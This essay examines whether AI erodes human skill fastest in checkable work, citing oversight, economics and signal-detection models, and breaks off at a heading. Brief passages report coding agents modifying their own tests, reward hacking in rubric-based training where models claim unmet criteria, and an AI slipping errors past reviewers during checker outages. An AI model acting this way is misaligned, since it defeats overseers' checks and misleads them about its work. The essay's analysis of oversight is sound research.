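# Does AI erode human skill fastest where answers can be checked?

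## What checkable work is, and three possible answers

When people hand work to a machine they stop practising it, and unpractised skills tend to fade. This worry is older than artificial intelligence, but AI is distinctive in that people first hand over work whose results someone can check quickly and by an agreed rule, such as computer code and mathematics. If human skill fades fastest there, the people who supervise AI may be losing the skills they need to do so in the fields where supervision ought to be easiest.

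Software is the clearest example of checkable work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee coding agents, which are AI programs that plan a change to a piece of software, edit the files and run the result with little help. One developer first agrees on a set of tests with the agent. Each test runs the code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. The agent then writes the code and runs the tests, and the developer looks at the results because that is easier than going through the code. Several developers treated passing tests as good evidence that the agent had done its job. One said that if the tests fully captured what the designer wanted, nobody would need to open the source folder again, and developers could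 treat it as "a complete black box".

It is hard to call this lazy. One programmer whose account appears in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from committing a few hundred lines of code a week to committing 10,000 to 20,000, and nobody reads 20,000 lines a week with care. But the developers had noticed a drawback. One of them wanted to make a very small change to agent-written code, something like a font size, and it took far longer than expected because the developer hadn't written the code. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test, and the paper points out that agents may modify their own tests.

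### Degrees of checkability

Work is checkable to the extent that someone can quickly and cheaply tell, by an agreed standard, whether its result is right. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which rates how exposed job tasks are to AI, scores how easily each task can be verified from 1 to 10. A task scores 10 if a program can check it with complete certainty, and 1 if checking it requires rare experts who disagree with one another and the task leaves nothing behind to inspect. Four classes are enough for most purposes.

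| Class | How anyone finds out whether the result is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | A program settles whether the result meets a stated specification | A proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step |
| Expert-checkable | A skilled person can judge the result much faster than produce it; an unskilled person cannot | The same proof written in ordinary prose |
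| Late-checkable | Only later events show | A ten-year investment |
| Contested | Competent people share no standard of correctness | Whether a novel's ending works |

The proof is in the table twice because a task's class depends on how somebody has set it up, and only loosely on its subject. A programmer may do work in all four classes in one day. A program can settle whether the code passes its tests. Someone who knows the business can judge whether the tests capture what the customer wanted. It will take three years to find out whether the design is still easy to change by then, and colleagues can argue about whether it is elegant.

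"Cheaply" needs care too. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) calls checking cheap when it takes less effort than solving the problem, and its examples include running a piece of code and clicking a web address to see whether it exists. Anyone can click a link, but judging whether the page supports the claim takes someone who knows the subject. So a check can be quick and still require long training. This matters most for expert-checkable work, where a judgement that takes a quarter of an hour depends on years of practice. If the practice stops, the check still takes a quarter of an hour, but the judgement is less reliable.

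Delay affects how skill forms. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, contrast weather forecasters with political pundits. In one classic study, when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, and they get this feedback daily for years. Pundits, whose predictions resolve late and ambiguously, do only slightly better than novices. The chapter adds that the task must also be predictable. Nobody becomes an expert at calling coin flips or, to a good approximation, at predicting changes in share prices. So in some work that can only be checked late, there may be little skill for AI to erode.

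Even quick feedback can be one-sided, revealing false alarms but not misses. The textbook example is apple tasting, described in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021). A learner looks at apples one at a time and tastes those that seem bad. Tasting shows whether an apple is bad, but wastes it if it is good. Apples that look fine go to market untasted, so the learner never finds out whether any of them were bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) has the same problem with a program that predicts whether a rough rule will disagree with an expert. When the program predicts agreement, "it never finds out if it was wrong".

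A code reviewer is in much the same position. Reviewers who reject sound code learn of the mistake when its author objects, but when they approve faulty code, usually nothing happens, perhaps for months. A reviewer who gradually stops noticing faults will therefore hear fewer complaints. One remedy from the apple-tasting literature is to taste a random sample of the apples that look fine, which for code would mean a second, thorough reading of a random sample of approved changes. Wrongful rejections can also be the errors that stay hidden. In an example from Larrick and Feiler, hiring managers see how their recruits turn out but not how the candidates they passed over would have done.

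### Doing the work, checking it, and never having learned it

Production skill is the ability to do the work, and checking skill is the ability to tell whether someone else's work is right. How much a person can have one without the other matters a lot, because supervision requires only checking skill.

According to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, the ability to check work is hardly separable from the ability to produce it. The paper argues that anyone who can decide whether a proof step is valid must be about as able as the person who wrote it, and often abler, since avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting one. It cites research by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates, asked whether a purported proof proved its theorem, could do poorly and rely on format, symbols and apparent authority. This is decent evidence that novices cannot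 check work, but much weaker evidence that experts who stop producing it will lose the ability to check it. Plenty of people who cannot sing, for example, can hear that a singer is flat. The gap between the two abilities presumably varies a lot from task to task.

People also have trouble judging their own checking skill. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had reviewed every line of a feature before releasing it, but it was written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes from earlier research that developers can have trouble telling correct from incorrect AI output even while they remain confident in their judgements. A failed test at least gives them a reason to look again.

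Someone who lacks a skill may never have learned it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" for regression through disuse and "never-skilling" for the failure to acquire a competence that should have formed. It also uses "mis-skilling" for the acquisition of a flawed competence that passes for real learning. In one of its examples, a second-year resident has a flawless AI-generated clinical note but struggles to explain the reasoning behind it. The example alone doesn't show whether the resident had forgotten how to reason through such a case or had never learned.

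Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling, because a deskilled worker's performance can be compared with their earlier record. To detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who trained with AI to people who trained without it, and the second group shrinks every year.

### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years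 watching a screen may now be a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and because understanding of a process "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after losing practice.

Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The designers also installed the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator does. The operator cannot retrace those decisions as they happen and can only judge, at a higher level, whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", and a developer who glances at test results instead of reading 20,000 lines of code has a rather similar one. The most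 successful automated systems, which hardly ever need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training their operators.

The 1983 paper also describes never-skilling, though it doesn't use the term. The first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

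Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper and Bainbridge's is a short argued essay, so neither measures how fast skill erodes. Bainbridge also did not compare checkable work with uncheckable work. The cases differ too, because a plant operator may have only seconds to act, whereas a code reviewer can run the tests again tomorrow, add new ones, or ask a second AI system to look for faults.

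Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI on tasks too hard or too numerous to judge unaided. These methods generally still require a person to judge something, so the skill that person has kept still matters.

### Three claims and three hypotheses

The view that AI erodes skill fastest in checkable work, and that supervision suffers for it, combines three claims: skill erodes faster in checkable work than elsewhere, the skills that erode include checking, and their loss makes supervision worse. Whether one claim is true doesn't settle whether the next is. Programmers might forget how to write a sorting routine but still be able to read and check one. Or mathematicians might lose the ability to spot a bad step by eye while Lean still catches every one. Supervision would then be no worse, at least until someone had to decide whether the formal statement Lean had checked was the intended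 theorem.

About the rate of erosion there are three rival hypotheses.

According to the direct hypothesis, erosion is worst in checkable work. AI is easiest to train on such work, a claim that the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states as a law, so people delegate more of it, and sooner, and practise it less. Gan and Gan (2026) use a formal model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* to argue that good automatic checks also weaken people's incentive to maintain their own checking skill. And if expertise forms best where feedback is quick and clear, people have the most skill to lose in checkable work. The hypothesis would be weakened if people who had delegated a checkable task for years did it as well without AI as they used to, while people who had delegated comparable uncheckable work did worse than before.

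The reverse hypothesis, based on the same facts about feedback, is that skill erodes most in uncheckable work. A programmer who is getting worse finds out when the tests fail, and can practise on problems with known answers. A strategist or an editor who is getting worse may get no sign of it, and Larrick and Feiler review research in which people without feedback held highly inflated beliefs about their own performance. If heavy AI users' unaided judgement held steady in contested work while their skill in coding or mathematics fell, that would count against the hypothesis. One weakness in the reasoning is that people learn only from feedback they receive. If an AI agent runs the tests, fixes its own failures and reports that the tests pass, the programmer learns nothing from the errors it caught.

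The spillover hypothesis is that checkable work teaches judgement people also need for work that nobody can check, so automating the checkable part could damage that judgement. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives the example of a junior lawyer, who learns how contracts are built by drafting them, reading precedents and making mistakes, and without that practice eventually cannot evaluate what the AI drafts. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the question of when a hypothetical lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts loses the feel for a strategic omission. Much of a draft is expert-checkable, but whether an omission is strategically wise may be late-checkable or contested. Bainbridge made a similar point, that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult.

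The main reason to doubt the spillover hypothesis is that expertise transfers poorly. Larrick and Feiler report little carry-over from one domain to another; being good at escaping checkmate doesn't make someone good at detecting fraud. The hypothesis depends on carry-over, though only within a profession. If lawyers who had never drafted routine contracts advised clients as shrewdly as those who had, that would be strong evidence against it.

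The direct and reverse hypotheses contradict each other. The spillover hypothesis is compatible with either, and that makes the testing awkward.

### The comparison that would decide

Researchers could settle the question by tracking unaided skill over time in people who use AI and people who do not, using matched tasks that differ in how easily the answers can be checked. "Unaided" means tested without AI. The researchers would need to measure production skill by having people do the work, and checking skill by planting errors in finished work and counting both the errors people miss and the sound work they wrongly reject.

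Some existing research is related to this question but doesn't answer it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tracked people's use of AI through a three-wave survey. The share treating AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. In the last wave, confidence on complex tasks was 63.6% for solving problems independently and 59.1% for verifying the AI's help. The paper presents its results as skill erosion. But these figures measure confidence, which is a poor proxy for skill, and the tasks differ in difficulty, which is separate from how easily their answers can be checked; a long multiplication, for example, is hard to do in one's head but trivial to check.

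Tasks that differ only in checkability are hard to find. Comparing programmers with literary critics, for example, would prove very little, because their work differs in many other ways. A better study would give two groups of programmers the same problems and the same AI, but give only one group a test suite. A similar study of forecasting could compare questions that resolve tomorrow with questions that resolve in five years. Researchers would also have to decide whether to hold the amount of delegation fixed. Doing so would test whether checkability itself speeds erosion. Letting people delegate as much as they like would instead show how fast they lose skill in practice, which matters because the direct hypothesis rests largely on people delegating more of the checkable work.

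A decline in skill is hard to measure in contested work, where competent people share no standard. Researchers can ask panels of experts to rank unlabelled work from before and after people began using AI, or they can study only tasks that can be checked later and wait for the outcomes. Both measures will be noisier than a score on a coding test, so a real decline could more easily go unnoticed. Studies may therefore find more erosion in checkable work partly because erosion is easier to detect there.

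Spillover between skills complicates the comparison further. Suppose a law firm automates its drafting, and its lawyers' strategic judgement then declines more than their drafting skill. A researcher might take this as support for the reverse hypothesis, even though automating the checkable work caused the decline. To separate the two explanations, the study needs one group that uses AI only for drafting and another that uses it only for strategy.

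## Why AI takes over checkable work first, and what that does to expertise

AI developers can train a model on checkable work with very little human help. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, gets a score, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model might write 16 solutions, and a program gives each a point if its final answer is correct and nothing if it isn't. In a widely used method called GRPO, the training software then compares each score with the average of the 16 and adjusts the model to make solutions like the above-average ones more likely. For code, the program runs tests instead of comparing answers. Nobody has to read the solutions, so the cycle can repeat as often as the developer can pay for the computing. But *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that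 the usefulness of this kind of training depends on having something to check the work against.

### Verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, turns this into a general claim: how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
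2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The check tracks real quality closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by degree, beyond pass or fail.

A sudoku has at least the first four properties. A new diet has almost none of them, since anyone can propose a diet in a sentence but it takes years to find out whether it works. The properties can also change. For example, a competition problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has written an answer key.

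"Proportional" is not meant literally here, because nobody has measured the relationship. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But as Wei points out, nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties, so they provide little information about progress on uncheckable work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It finds that AI passed human experts first on bounded tasks with clear scoring. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023 experts scored 65% on it and the best model scored 39%, but models passed the experts within about a year. There is no equivalent score for work such as running a school well.

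A second reason checkable work goes first is that people are more willing to hand over work when they can tell whether it was done correctly. This would apply even if AI were equally good at everything. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can judge in seconds.

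### Training on work without an answer key

Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to less checkable work by grading answers against rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medical and science questions. For each question, an AI model looked at a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 weighted criteria. A second model, the judge, graded the answers of the model in training. In one version, the judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An automatic check is a special case of this method with only one criterion.

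The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained only on a judge's rating from 1 to 10. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On GPQA's hardest questions, the gain was up to 7%. The GPQA result is probably more trustworthy because GPQA is multiple choice, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored the HealthBench answers and had also graded answers during training.

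A year later, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as their example of a weak judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model using its grades and regularly had three stronger models grade the same answers. Among the medical criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the weak judge had accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. When they trained with a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

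Even the stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics left things out. Graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less to the point. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models increasingly wrote that they had satisfied the rubric even when the derivation it required was missing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to fix such problems by hiding a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

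Rubrics have therefore narrowed but not closed the gap between checkable and other work. They help most with expert-checkable work, where specialists can say what a good answer contains. In contested work, a rubric can only record one party's taste. Rubrics also improve training on checkable work. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they can penalise bad reasoning steps in mathematics that a check of the final answer would miss. Since AI improves at checkable work too, the order in which people hand over work probably won't change much.

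### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues build an economic model on the difference between doing work and checking it. Each task has a cost to automate, c_A, which rises with the task's complexity and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to check:

c_H = w(S) · t_fb / S

S is the checker's stock of expertise, and w(S) is the wage it commands. The feedback lag, t_fb, is the time until a result is known to be right or wrong, which is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. Expertise lowers the cost of checking because an expert can foresee how something will turn out without waiting for it. But experts also earn higher wages. If doubling the expertise doubles the wage, the cost of checking stays the same, and if it triples the wage, the cost rises by 50%.

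A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than the human wage. The firm can afford to check the result if the cost of checking, c_H, is below its checking budget, B. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is cheaper** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Person is cheaper** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

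The Runaway Risk Zone is the worrying one because firms there gain by using output that nobody has properly checked. They may use a second AI to check the first, but both may miss the same errors.

The formula fits late-checkable work much better than expert-checkable work. Checking a long proof can take a referee a month of skilled attention, and t_fb is an odd way to represent that effort because the referee isn't waiting for any event.

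Two processes change the zones over time. Catalini and colleagues call one the Codifier's Curse. Experts who check AI output leave a record of corrections, labels and code reviews, which developers use to train the next model. An expert gains little by refusing to take part, since a competitor will probably do the work for pay. As a small example, Gunjal and colleagues used some of the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench as training rewards. This process makes expertise less scarce and so less valuable, but it doesn't make experts forget what they know.

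### The Missing Junior Loop

The other process does reduce expertise. Junior workers traditionally learn by doing routine work, so if machines do that work, fewer people become experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop and describe it with an equation:

dS/dt = δ · T_e^γ · (T_m + σ·T_sim)^(1−γ) − d·S

- dS/dt is the rate at which expertise, S, changes over time.
- T_e is time spent on theoretical education.
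- T_m is time spent on hands-on measurable work, the kind that machines take over first.
- T_sim is time spent on simulated practice, such as mock trials.
- σ, between 0 and 1, is the fidelity of the simulation. At σ = 0.5, an hour of simulation teaches as much as half an hour of real work.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of theory relative to practice.
- δ is how much expertise a given amount of learning produces.
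- d, where it multiplies S, is the share of expertise that fades each year.

The first part of the equation is learning and the second is forgetting. Expertise settles where the two are equal, at a level proportional to T_e^γ · (T_m + σ·T_sim)^(1−γ).

Suppose a lawyer spends 20 hours a week drafting routine contracts, and AI cuts this to 5. Study time stays the same, and theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5), so long-run expertise is proportional to the square root of practice hours. Without simulated practice, a quarter of the hours gives half the expertise. If the firm replaces the 15 lost hours with simulated drafting, and each simulated hour is worth half a real one (σ = 0.5), the lawyer has the equivalent of 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 hours of real practice. Expertise then recovers to about 79% of its old level, the square root of 12.5/20.

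The decline is slow. If expertise fades at 10% a year (d = 0.1), half of the adjustment takes about seven years. By then, a veteran who started at 100 and is heading for 50 will be at 75, a drop that colleagues might not notice. A newcomer who starts from zero under the new arrangement will be at 25 after seven years, when the old arrangement would have brought them to 50. The same equation produces both deskilling (the veteran's 25% loss) and never-skilling (the newcomer's 50% shortfall), and never-skilling does proportionally more damage early on.

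These values are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of the parameters, and the results depend heavily on them. If practice matters more than theory (γ = 0.2), cutting the hours to a quarter leaves 33% of the expertise, and if theory matters more (γ = 0.8), it leaves 76%. In a simpler version of the paper's equation, expertise is proportional to hours, so only a quarter would be left. At d = 0.3, half of the adjustment would take a little over two years instead of seven. The paper cites a fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but that is evidence about hiring, and we can infer little from it about how much anyone has learned.

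### Which expertise is lost

In the Missing Junior Loop, automating checkable work erodes the judgement that people need for the rest, which is the spillover hypothesis. S is expertise for *unmeasured* work: steering AI, handling unusual cases, and judging results that have no reliable metric. An hour of measured work counts the same whoever does it, and machines can replace it one for one. Because the model has no variable for skill at measured work, it doesn't support the direct hypothesis, that skill erodes fastest in checkable work.

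Rearranging the formula for c_H also shows that people can afford to check a task only if its feedback lag is shorter than B·S/w. If expertise halves while wages and budgets stay the same, the longest affordable lag halves too. A firm that could afford to check work with a lag of up to a year can now afford to check only work with a lag of up to six months. It can still check for compiler errors, but it can no longer properly check a software design whose faults take nine months to appear. Supervision therefore fails first in the least checkable fields, where feedback is slowest, which is roughly the opposite of the original worry.

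This is partly true by definition, though. Once a program can run a check, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than human verification, so their model can't show whether programmers are getting worse at noticing what their tests miss. The model also holds wages fixed. If less expert checkers are paid less, some or all of the increase in checking costs disappears.

The equation treats every hour of routine work as equally instructive, but a lawyer presumably learns more from the fifth confidentiality agreement than from the five-hundredth. Much less expertise is lost if AI takes over only the repetitive hours, but the loss could be larger than the equation predicts if AI takes over a junior's first fifty agreements.

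The equation leaves out time spent checking other people's or machines' work, which implies that a partner who reviews drafts all day learns nothing from it. That is surely wrong as a general claim, but it may be less wrong than it looks, because reviewers seldom hear about the faults they missed.

σ cannot exceed 1, so people never learn more from an hour of simulation than from an hour of work. Yet the same paper predicts that AI-generated simulations will be far more efficient than on-the-job training. If so, expertise could recover fully, or even rise. Good practice material is easiest to make where there is an answer key, which fits the reverse hypothesis.

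Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, gives a rival account in which hours of practice hardly matter. Novices learn by working beside an expert and become as skilled as that expert. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer juniors. The others work for weaker experts and learn less, even though all the juniors still have entry-level jobs and plenty of practice. The effect reverses if automation lets the best experts supervise more projects and so take on more juniors overall. Ide's basic model assumes that all routine tasks are equally good for learning, but an extension drops this assumption. If Ide is right, a law firm that wants to preserve expertise should worry more about whom its juniors work for than about how many contracts they draft.

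### Expert tasks and inexpert tasks

The economists Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the most or the least expert parts of a job. In their model, each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task that machines don't. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

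Autor and Thompson's main example compares two groups of American clerks whose routine work was about equally exposed to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as flagging certain prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measure how expert a task is by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. This measure is crude, but it predicts wages.

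Expertise here means what a job requires, and that can fall without any worker losing a skill. Inventory clerks didn't need to forget anything for their job to require less, because less qualified people could now do it. The effect on supervision might be much the same as if workers had lost skills, since the person checking the machine would know less than their predecessor.

The data on accounting clerks can't rule out the Missing Junior Loop, although the clerks look like a counterexample because computers took over their routine work and the job became more expert. Their workforce shrank and their pay rose, which could have happened because the job became more demanding or because fewer people were learning to do it. Autor and Thompson mention a third possibility, that employment fell because demand for the clerks' output had run its course.

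It is also unclear whether programmers and mathematicians will end up more like the inventory clerks or the accounting clerks. Computers took over work that people could write down as explicit rules, much of it fairly simple, whereas AI takes over work that people can check, which may be very difficult, as the GPQA questions are. In mathematics, proving things is highly checkable and also among the most expert parts of the job. If AI does the proving and people keep the teaching and administration, mathematicians could end up like the inventory clerks. In law, AI may mostly take over routine drafting and leave the advice to people, which would make lawyers more like the accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson apply the argument to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), where they say the same technology can open some occupations to more people and raise the barriers to others.

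Their argument also shows that the skill equation leaves out an incentive. When automation makes the remaining expertise more valuable, that expertise pays better, so people have more reason to acquire it.

### Does better AI make human judgement more valuable?

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) are more optimistic about what people will be left with. They separate the skill of carrying out a task from two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement is the ability to see what could be improved, and payoff judgement is the ability to choose the right action once the situation is clear. A product designer with drafting software no longer needs to draw well, but still has to notice what is wrong with the product.

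In the simplest version of their model, a worker keeps improving a design until they can't think of another improvement. Let p be the chance of spotting another improvement each time, and M the net value of each one. The expected total value is p·M/(1−p), which is M for a worker with p = 0.5 and 9M for one with p = 0.9. If a better tool adds one dollar to M, the first worker gains one dollar and the second gains nine. Better tools therefore make opportunity judgement, the ability to spot improvements, more important and skill at execution less important.

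They also argue that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because automating a task completely requires someone to settle the judgements in advance, whereas a person with a good tool can adapt. The history they cite gives this some support, since AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching completely.

Catalini and colleagues have two replies. The first is that AI agents will also learn to spot opportunities and choose actions, which will shrink the human advantage in flexibility. This is a forecast, and telephone switchboards are a poor guide to machines that learn from experts' corrections. The second, which doesn't depend on a forecast, is that a person who can judge the work of one agent doesn't have enough time to judge the work of a hundred. Human judgement could therefore become extremely valuable and still cover only a small part of what the machines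 produce.

The bicycle model treats judgement as a fixed trait that practice neither builds nor maintains. This seems to be its weakest point on the question of erosion, and neither reply addresses it. The model also predicts that people with better tools put less effort into each improvement. If judgement comes from that effort, they will lose it just as it becomes more valuable. The effect may depend on the kind of judgement. A designer who has never done a stress calculation by hand can still see that customers struggle to open a lid, but might not notice when the software reports an impossible load.

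## How better automatic checking can reduce the skill people keep

An organisation influences how much checking skill its staff keep by deciding how much practice and training to pay for. Gan and Gan model this decision, and their result is the most direct formal case for the hypothesis that erosion is worst in checkable work. They imagine a team that maintains an important software service. The staff review changes, but an automated checker does much of the detailed work. If the checker goes down, or the software changes so much that the checker no longer covers part of it, experienced staff are supposed to check the changes themselves. In the model, the better the checker has been, the less able they are to do this.

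The staff's reserve is the checking skill they still have when the usual automatic check is missing. Comparing this reserve with the automatic checker's contribution requires a measure that works for both people and programs.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of errors they catch. It means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. It needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound work they reject.

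Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each piece of work gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty work looks more suspicious on average, but the impressions are noisy, so some sound work looks worse than some faulty work. The reviewer rejects anything above a certain level of suspicion. If the noise follows a bell curve, the distance between the average faulty piece and the average sound piece, in standard deviations of the noise, is

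d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of sound work has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who catches 98% of errors but rejects half of the sound work also has a d′ of about 2. Both are equally good at telling errors from sound work, and they differ only in how suspicious something must look before they reject it.

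In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

When two independent sources of evidence are combined in the best way, the squares of their d′ values add. Suppose a person and a program each score the same change for signs of a fault, the noise in their scores is unrelated, and each score is scaled so that its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best way to combine the scores is to multiply each by that checker's d′ and add the results. The average gap between faulty and sound work is then d₁² + d₂², and the standard deviation of the noise is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives a combined d′ of √(d₁² + d₂²). For example, a person and a program that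 each have a d′ of 1 reach 1.41 together.

That is the best case. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate that the same pair reaches a d′ of only about 1.3 if the program gives just a yes-or-no warning, as most software tests do. If the program has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. If people trust the program too much or too little, the pair can do worse than its better member alone.

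### Why an extra unit of skill loses value

Gan and Gan add up three sources of evidence:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline, set at 0.25, is what someone without specialist training would notice. Skill is what training and practice add to that. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

Suppose an organisation could raise its staff's skill from 2 units to 3. During a checker outage, the extra unit raises the share of errors detected from 44% to 56%, a gain of 12 percentage points. With a weak checker running (a d′² of 2.25), the gain is 7.5 points. With a strong one (a d′² of 16), it is about 0.1 of a point, because the checker and staff with 2 units of skill together already catch more than 99% of errors.

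A better checker makes an extra unit of skill less useful when there is no outage, which is four-fifths of the time in the model's main illustration. The unit is as useful as before during an outage, so its total value falls. Its cost stays the same, so an organisation that weighs costs against benefits will keep less skill.

Staff in the illustration lose 15% of their skill each period. The organisation can replace the lost skill by leaving some routine work to people as practice, which gives up some of the speed of automation, or by paying for separate training. It chooses the mix that minimises the total of lost speed, training costs and expected harm from missed errors. It foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm itself, so neither complacency nor indifference to customers explains its choice.

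### The illustration

These are the results for three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. Each organisation's checker fails after a long period without an outage.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection with checker working | Detection when checker first fails | Detection after 5 periods | Detection after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
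| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In the middle row, staff catch 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate when the checker fails, so d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. The square of d′ is 2.71, of which 0.25 is the baseline and 2.46 is skill. A working checker adds 6.25, which raises the square to 8.96 and d′ to 2.99. With the checker working, staff therefore catch 91.1% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

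Staff at the organisation with the strongest checker keep so little skill that they are not much better than untrained people, who would catch about 13%. They start rebuilding their skill as soon as the outage begins, and after ten periods they are only about 6 points behind staff at the organisation with the weakest checker. This recovery may not be quick, because the model doesn't fix the length of a period. At a loss of 15% per period, people who never practise would lose four-fifths of their skill in ten periods.

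These outcomes are all simulated from assumed values. Gan and Gan cite colonoscopy, where doctors' unaided detection fell after AI came into routine use, and similar concerns about pilots, but they acknowledge that neither example isolates the mechanism. The model therefore shows only that a well-run organisation could lose skill in this way.

The organisation with the strongest checker has not clearly made a mistake, either. Over a long period that includes both working spells and outages, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During outages alone, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. If errors arrive at a steady rate, the lower overall miss rate outweighs the extra misses during outages.

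The trade is worse if errors cluster in outages. For example, a large change to the software might disable the checker and introduce new bugs. An AI system trying to get something past its reviewers would have the best chance at the start of an outage, when 78.5% of errors get through. Gan and Gan therefore consider a minimum standard, under which the organisation must always have enough skill to catch at least half of errors without its checker. This adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strongest checker and nothing to the costs of the other two. Accepting more false alarms during an outage also helps. If the organisation with the strongest checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start of the outage instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill.

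Organisations that don't bear all the harm keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill, compared with 2.46 if it bore all the harm. It catches 23% of errors when the checker fails.

### Why a promise to retrain isn't enough

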